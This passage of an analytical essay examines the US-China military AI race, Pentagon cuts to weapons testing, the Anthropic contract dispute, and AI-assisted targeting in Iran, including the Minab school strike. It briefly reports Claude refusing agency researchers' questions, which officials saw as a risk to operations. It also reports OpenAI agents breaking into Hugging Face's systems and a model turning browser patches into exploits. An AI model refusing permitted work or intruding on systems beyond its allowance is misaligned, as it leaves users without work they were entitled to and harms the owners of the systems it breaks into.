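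China's domestic chips won't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output of AI computing power could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. China makes up part of the difference by renting and smuggling chips. Epoch finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

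The United States' lead over China is much smaller in AI models than in computing power. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power but is only about six and a half months ahead in models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that helps explain the difference. A 16-to-one advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that through distillation.

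Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lead. Rhodium Group projects ratios for 2030 of between three to one and 17 to one. If the same rule still held, those ratios would give leads of about five and 13 months before any distillation. The best and worst outcomes of chip policy would then differ by about eight months, less than the 12 months between the two states' fielding times in the example above.

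Recent events give some support to the controls. Z.ai reportedly delayed new models after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that the tighter rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months, from between three and six, but nobody has yet measured the effect. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, already calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says the laboratories stay close only through talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation.

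Chip controls can delay China for only a limited number of years, so their value also depends on whether AI becomes decisive in that time. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strict sanctions, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s. But it concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI progressed more slowly than the paper predicts.

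How long a lead in AI weapons lasts depends heavily on where the model runs. Large models that plan operations or search for software flaws need data centres full of advanced chips. A drone needs only a small computing module, and the one in the V2U shows how hard it is to keep such parts from an enemy. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Chip controls can therefore do much more to preserve a lead in cyber operations than a lead in drone guidance.

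### Combat data

The argument that data gathered in use can preserve a lead is strongest for an army at war. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it held two million hours of footage. Developers can use such footage to train software to recognize camouflaged vehicles from above, in snow or through smoke. The United States has also gathered data by using AI targeting in Iran.

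How long data help a military keep a lead in AI depends on what the data describe. A list of the frequencies that enemy jammers use may be worthless in two weeks. Pictures of a tank stay useful for years, until crews change its shape, as Russian crews did in 2024 when they covered tanks with metal sheds to stop drones.

Raw footage isn't ready for use either. Qian notes that recent gains in the best models come increasingly from the later stages of training, which need specialised data that people have to prepare. China could obtain Russian footage but still lack enough experts to label it. Ukraine has the same problem with its own recordings, though it can ask the crews what happened.

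### Restricted access to cyber models

A lead in AI models turns into a military lead most directly in cyber operations. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there because software needs no supply lines. An intelligence agency can use a better model within days, without building drones or retraining an army, so it avoids most of the months of fielding time that can erase a lead elsewhere.

American developers have kept their strongest cyber models from the general public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations. Restricting access makes distillation harder and gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, when they can use the best models to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. If the gap in models is four to seven months, defenders have about that long to make repairs.

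Open-weight models end that period permanently, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The White House's voluntary review of new models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used one called GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

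A second-best model may also be good enough for an attacker. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay before Firefox users receive security fixes. Firefox's developers publish the corrected code before users get the update, and the correction shows where the flaw is. For six versions of the browser, the model turned such corrections into working attacks at a cost of about $1,000 each. Faster updates would protect users from these attacks, but a more advanced American model doesn't.

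### AI that speeds up AI research

All these estimates assume that the leader and the follower progress at about the same rate. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the laboratory with the best AI could widen its lead.

In 2026, both leading American laboratories published measurements that point in that direction. Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also said Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

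The companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 per cent rating. More importantly, the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If research steps have to follow one another and AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly, the other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so research becomes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI does its share only twice as fast, research speeds up by about 15 per cent. Waiting for computing power to run experiments would reduce the gain further.

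A lead can grow without limit only if the feedback sustains itself. If AI makes research 10 per cent faster, the resulting improvements add another 5 per cent, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains level off at 20 per cent. If each round added at least as much as the last, the gains would grow without limit. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

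That finding is compatible with the laboratories' figures, because AI can do a large and rapidly growing share of the work while each round of improvement still yields less than the one before. The finding doesn't rule out a change, and the jump from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a reason to keep measuring.

Even a limited speed-up in research from using AI could lengthen the American lead. If it made American research 20 per cent faster and Chinese research no faster, American laboratories would make 14.4 months' worth of progress in a year, and a seven-month lead would grow to about nine and a half months. But Chinese laboratories also use AI, including their own open-weight models, to write code, so the real difference in speed is probably smaller. An armed force that took 18 months to field each new model could lose the extra two and a half months in procurement.

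## Does the race weaken testing and safeguards?

Testing adds to the time between a new AI model's release and its use by troops, so an armed force that wants to field models sooner has a reason to cut testing. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the United States, because auditors, journalists and courts have examined what the Pentagon has done since 2025.

### The January 2026 memorandum

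Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores part of an instruction to a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle.

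Hegseth thus decides in advance that losing time is worse than an accident for every kind of system. He may well be right about software that summarises reports, since a reader can check a summary against the original. For software that picks targets, whether he is right depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how often staff notice them. Testing is the main way to find that out before a war.

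He also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. This is to be a primary criterion for buying models. A new version can behave differently from the last, so testers have to repeat much of their work each time, and a month is short for trials in realistic conditions. The target doesn't forbid testing, though, and a headquarters could use a new model for paperwork while testers decide whether it is fit for combat.

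Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that rushing the evaluation defeats the purpose of the deadline, because if nobody has worked out where a model fails, its users learn not to trust it and find ways around it.

Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The board can't waive operational testing of major weapons, because Congress requires it by statute. But many safeguards specific to AI are only Pentagon policy. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review most new designs before development and again before fielding. The board may be able to waive a rule of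 that kind.

The memorandum also gives project leaders an incentive to hurry. It requires measurements of how fast they deploy AI, how many people use it and how much it helps missions, and future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. It does not require any measurement of errors or accidents. A tool that fails often would presumably score badly on mission impact, but a rare but serious fault might not show up in the figures for years.

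Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal", but they object that the Pentagon did not expand its capacity to evaluate AI at the same time. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump made assurance (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of four pillars of national security policy on AI. As Kane and Chaudhry point out, he assigned it no office or money, while keeping the one-month target for new models. The Pentagon has also struggled to move quickly, missing a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

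### "Any lawful use"

The January memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted models free of usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. AI companies had been setting their own limits on what customers could do with their models, so the clause removes a safeguard that came from outside the Pentagon.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The first limit was partly a judgement about testing, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the best models weren't yet reliable enough for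 such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

The Pentagon's principle is reasonable in a democracy, where elected leaders, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. But American law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, so under an "any lawful use" clause the main limit on them is the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

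On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts as a supply-chain risk. He acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts. Meanwhile, American forces were using Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, calling its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in the case covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system, and the judge did not accept that it applied to Anthropic.

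On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in that case covers risks from "any person", so the majority thought the government did not have to show hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

The government's evidence in Washington was partly about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That worry is legitimate, but a military can test for such refusals before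 it relies on a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one law, but an injunction blocks it from using the other. The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the court hadn't decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree.

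Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. It then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons. In late February 2026, within hours of the breakdown between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said the contract prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

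OpenAI said that its limits refer to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen them. It also planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve security-cleared staff. These are real protections if they work as described. But the limit on weapons adopts the Pentagon's existing standard, whereas Anthropic had asked for a stricter one.

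By 1 May the Pentagon had approved eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks, up from one. A company that insists on its own limits can now expect to lose the work to one that doesn't. In the racing models, competitors weaken each other's safeguards in much the same way, but here the competitors are American companies.

### Fewer independent testers

In operational testing, troops use a weapon in realistic conditions before the armed forces buy it in large numbers. The army, navy and air force run most of these tests themselves. A small Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves their plans, checks the results and sends its own assessment to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles jammed in combat in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed in tests.

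The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, can't stop a weapon from going into production. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, notes that the defence secretary can order full production despite a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter. But the report has to reach Congress before the Pentagon can buy more than a limited first batch.

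In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memorandum, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* reports that he said the office was doing redundant work, and that a smaller one would get weapons to troops faster and save $300 million a year.

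The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
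| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The Pentagon had restored about a quarter of the lost posts by January 2026. Cyber, the area closest to software, had nearly recovered, while land warfare had barely changed. Counts of the original staff differ. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress who oppose the cuts cite a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts. Both counts show a reduction to 30.

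The office also reduced the number of weapon programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Before the staff cuts, it had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post. That rose to almost six when the office had 30 posts, then fell to just under four when it had 45 in January. With all 265 programmes, the January figure would have been almost six, so the workload eased partly because the office no longer oversees 92 of them.

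One of the weapons it dropped from operational-test oversight is the Army's new rifle, the XM7. The office's latest annual report had found that the rifle, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. POGO points out that the M16, which the XM7 is meant to succeed, is one of the reasons the office exists.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that staff had taken on more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know. The office also lost its outside contractors, who managed its test data, and for about two months its staff had no access to the central collection.

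GAO's main warning, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), is that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". With fewer independent testers, fewer people outside the programme will know about a weapon's faults, so a drop in reported faults wouldn't show that weapons had become safer. The public can also see less. According to the letter to Hegseth, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. It had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports.

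Fast-track programmes may get the least scrutiny. The Pentagon has about 110 projects on a route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, and in February 2026 its testing office was overseeing only 15 of them. GAO reported concerns that the armed services might be choosing this route to avoid operational testing.

These cuts affect every kind of weapon, including the quantum sensors the Pentagon aims to field by 2028. The January memorandum applies only to AI.

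### What ten AI projects reported

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a study of how the Pentagon applies its own rules for responsible AI. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six broader tenets in 2021, which cover areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to speed up adoption, because people use a system more readily when they trust it. The tenets are guidance in a memorandum and don't have the force of a departmental instruction.

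The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO chose ten, each from a different part of the department, and surveyed an official about each. They included tools that recognise targets, process surveillance and help commanders choose tactics. An NPR story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
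- Four said the requirements for their project weren't aligned with the tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.
- Most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some were still at an early stage.

The first result is less alarming than it sounds, because a team has to look for risks to find any, and the six may have been more careful than the other four. The second is more worrying, because requirements determine what a supplier has to build and what testers check. If nobody requires a way to switch a system off, for example, it can pass every test without one. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this result more strongly than NPR, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets.

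GAO selected only ten of 378 projects, so they can't show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. A single survey also can't show whether safeguards have weakened.

Staffing is a clearer sign of priorities. The division that helps the rest of the department apply the tenets had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the council meant to coordinate this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

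### A new command for autonomous weapons

Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that without new legislation the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers.

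In a letter of 19 October, the same leaders promised that results in competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk also quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". This is much like operational testing, since real users would try the drones in realistic conditions. It could be better than a single formal trial, because software changes after the trial ends.

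The main weakness is that the command would not be independent. Its job would be to spread autonomous weapons quickly, so it would have an interest in finding that they work. Evidence from combat also comes only after soldiers have relied on the weapon. The letter doesn't say when operational testing will begin.

### What delay costs

Slow procurement can also kill soldiers. In February 2005, American Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured trucks built to survive roadside bombs, which were then killing more American troops than any other weapon. The request stalled, and the Pentagon didn't buy the trucks in large numbers until 2007, after Robert Gates, the new defence secretary, made them his top priority. Critics within the Marine Corps blamed the delay for hundreds of deaths.

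That case supports Hegseth's general point, but the trucks were held up because officials were slow to act on the request, not because of testing. Once Gates intervened, the Pentagon tested the vehicles while factories were already building them. GAO thinks better testing could often save time. In December 2025, GAO recommended bringing in testers at the start and testing in short, repeated rounds, as leading companies do, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. A fault takes less time to fix in a prototype than in a finished weapon. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but according to the August letter to Hegseth, it had not yet acted on any.

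A former senior official told Defense One that the cut to the testing office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the armed services still do the testing and write the first evaluations. The official would have been more concerned by a change in testing standards, which the cut didn't involve. But less than eight months later, the January memorandum gave a board the power to waive any testing rule that isn't in statute. The official's argument also depends on the services keeping their own testers, and the letter to Hegseth refers to the services reducing their testing capacity as well.

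### Rivalry, savings and politics

Hegseth calls military AI a race several times in the January memorandum, and once an "AI arms race". But in the unclassified text he names no rival country and no foreign system that could get ahead if the Pentagon took longer over testing. This makes it hard to tell whether officials are responding to a rival's actions or using the idea of a race to support changes they wanted anyway.

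The decision to cut the testing office looks more like budget cutting. Hegseth cited redundant and non-essential work in his order and claimed a large saving. The Pentagon later confirmed that the Department of Government Efficiency, which was then cutting staff across the federal government, took part in the internal review. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to support the decision. Speed was one of the stated aims, but Hegseth could have pursued it by paying for faster testing.

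Politics had more to do with the Anthropic dispute than the race with China did. The "any lawful use" clause is in the same paragraph as an attack on diversity programmes and "social ideology" in AI models. Neither court's explanation of the dispute involves anything China did. The San Francisco judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, but the appeals court thought the cause was the company's refusal of a contract term.

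The timing also suggests that rivalry isn't the main cause. The Pentagon already saw China as its chief long-term competitor in 2018, before it adopted the ethical principles, the tenets and the 64 tasks. Officials argued at the time that safeguards would help the United States compete. The January memorandum doesn't fully explain the neglect of those safeguards either, since the coordinating council stopped meeting more than a year before it.

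People who blame the race can reply that competition has intensified since then. Chinese developers now match American models within months, and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly drones change. That probably explains the 30-day target and the new command, but not why the Pentagon would leave seven of ten posts empty in a division set up to speed adoption, or why it would put off finding a rifle's faults.

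Rivalry with China therefore seems to explain the deadlines, while cost-saving and politics explain most of the loss of testing staff. Talk of a race may still have made the cuts easier to defend, since objectors can seem to be helping China. If this is right, a slowdown in China's programmes would weaken the case for the deadlines but wouldn't by itself restore the testing staff.

### China and Russia

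Far less is known about how China and Russia test military AI. Neither has an equivalent of the GAO that publishes criticism of its armed forces, and a journalist who obtained an internal memorandum in either country would risk prison.

In 2022 Xi Jinping approved a regulation on testing China's military equipment that includes trials in combat-like conditions and further checks after a weapon enters service. Chinese military writers also worry about unreliable AI. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their journal articles and found that many of the writers doubted the armed forces had good enough data or testing to trust AI in battle.

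Corruption may weaken testing in practice, whatever the rules require. Li Shangfu ran China's military procurement from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. The Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for taking bribes. If suppliers could bribe officials to win contracts, they may also have been able to bribe them for good test results.

China's command system could make its armed forces either more or less willing to use autonomous weapons. Political officers share authority with commanders, and the Communist Party insists on central control, so leaders may be reluctant to let a machine act alone. But leaders who don't trust their officers might prefer a machine that follows orders. At the United Nations in 2022, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they combine five features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. Very few militaries would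 want such a weapon, so this definition excludes almost nothing they would want to use.

Russia has also told UN meetings that humans should keep control of weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. The most detailed public evidence about its testing concerns the Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank that Russia tried out in Syria. Russian military researchers reported in 2018 that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. In towns, the radio link worked only over a few hundred metres. The maker said it had fixed the problems, and Russia accepted the vehicle into service in early 2019.

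In that case Russian forces did test a system in realistic conditions, and their researchers recorded serious faults. Outsiders can't tell whether the faults were fixed before the vehicle entered service. They know even less about the AI drones that Russia now uses in Ukraine, where new systems are often tested in combat.

Neither the American officials who believe that their rivals are skipping tests nor their critics can prove they are right. That uncertainty can keep a race going, as it did during the Manhattan Project.

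## What speed has gained and cost in combat and in simulation

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign in the war with Iran, on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth told the Pentagon that "speed wins". American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said a program called Maven Smart System had identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons.

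### How Maven turns data into a strike

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, and the data company Palantir builds it. It is a decision-support system, so a person gives the order to attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses Pentagon demonstrations and company documents to describe how it works:

1. Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since.
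2. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that may be a target, and analysts check the label.
3. A user picks a target. Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, showing the time to strike, distance and fuel needed.
4. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through drones or satellites.

During the campaign, Maven also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Such models let staff ask questions in ordinary language, search thousands of detections for patterns and draft possible courses of action. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, but outsiders can't tell how many of those came from Claude, from image recognition or from lists planners drew up before the war.

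Project Maven saves time mostly by gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran it, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting material and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, they could handle about 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one. This is the best argument that speed need not mean carelessness, but it assumes that analysts would still spend as long analysing each target and that they never notice contradictions while collecting the material.

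In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold increase. Citing her book, Kane and Chaudhry give a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, about five times the number American forces struck on the first day in Iran.

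### What the extra speed was worth

The opening pace in Iran was more than double that of the 2003 invasion, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Maven probably helped, but so did prior planning and the number of aircraft and missiles available. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed. The Pentagon did disclose that classified use of the system rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. That increase shows that staff relied on Maven but not that their decisions improved, and a count of targets does not show how many were worth hitting.

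Speed is most valuable against targets that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers and related sites, yet the US Air Force's survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. If a launcher crew can fire and leave within 20 minutes, a strike that takes hours to prepare will hit empty ground, while one that takes ten minutes might work. An extra day of checking usually matters much less when the target is a building, although the attacker may lose the element of surprise.

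### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources disagree on the death toll. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

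The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls around it, separate entrances and a playground. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

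The Pentagon began a full investigation in March and had not published its findings by mid-October. Officials familiar with it told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI had contributed. According to their account in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also said that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

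Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests staff had been relying on Maven for a check it did not yet perform, though the new tools may only have improved an existing check.

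Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people for the error. Specialists can compare new and old satellite images to look for changes, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked them to. This is compatible with what the officials told Bloomberg, because staff who assume that software is doing a check have made a human mistake, even if the software made it easier.

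A separate inquiry by experts working for the UN Human Rights Council reported on 17 September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* adds that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior commander was there and did not adequately verify it. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was reckless and a war crime. Their findings are not legally binding, and the State Department rejected the report.

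No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. The claim that staff relied too heavily on AI is credible, but it comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation. The failure to update the intelligence is better established, because the leaked findings and the UN inquiry agree on it.

American forces have made this kind of error without AI. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target and tried to raise them, but the strike went ahead.

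A faster campaign can cause more deaths at the same error rate. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and nobody catches it, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will make a mistake about every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 will make one about every day. Lawfare makes a similar argument about bad data, and contends that the American military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional commitment to use them.

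### An approval button

On 16 September, the day before the UN experts reported, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The commission is a body of the House of Representatives but can't pass laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

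In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the official reassurance that humans would always decide what to shoot. The same statement, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but a person can make every decision and still have no practical way of finding out that the map is wrong.

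Reports about Israel's war in Gaza suggest that a person may approve a strike after very little checking. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

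### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have published much more about an older failure. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. It can fire automatically or wait for a human. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, identified several causes:

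- The software mistook the descending Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The crew received no electronic signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for a second type of signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
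- Their training had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

The crew thought a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

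The software made the first mistake in both cases. In White's case, the system was set to automatic, so it then attacked when the crew was only preparing to. In the Tornado's case, a human fired, but the crew trusted the system and didn't challenge the software's mistake. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, blamed an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

That trust had a reasonable origin, since a crew under missile attack may have no time to investigate each object. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, one of them heading for the coalition's ground headquarters in Kuwait. But the designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, and most of what the crews saw was friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. At that volume, a fatal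 misclassification on one flight in 20,000 would cause about two losses.

### Could software check better than tired staff?

In a conference speech that Breaking Defense reported, Stanley raised the opposite possibility, that humans and machines could catch each other's mistakes. Software doesn't get tired, and it could compare the newest satellite image of every target with older ones. A language model could also search separate archives for a note like the one from 2019, if someone had connected the archives.

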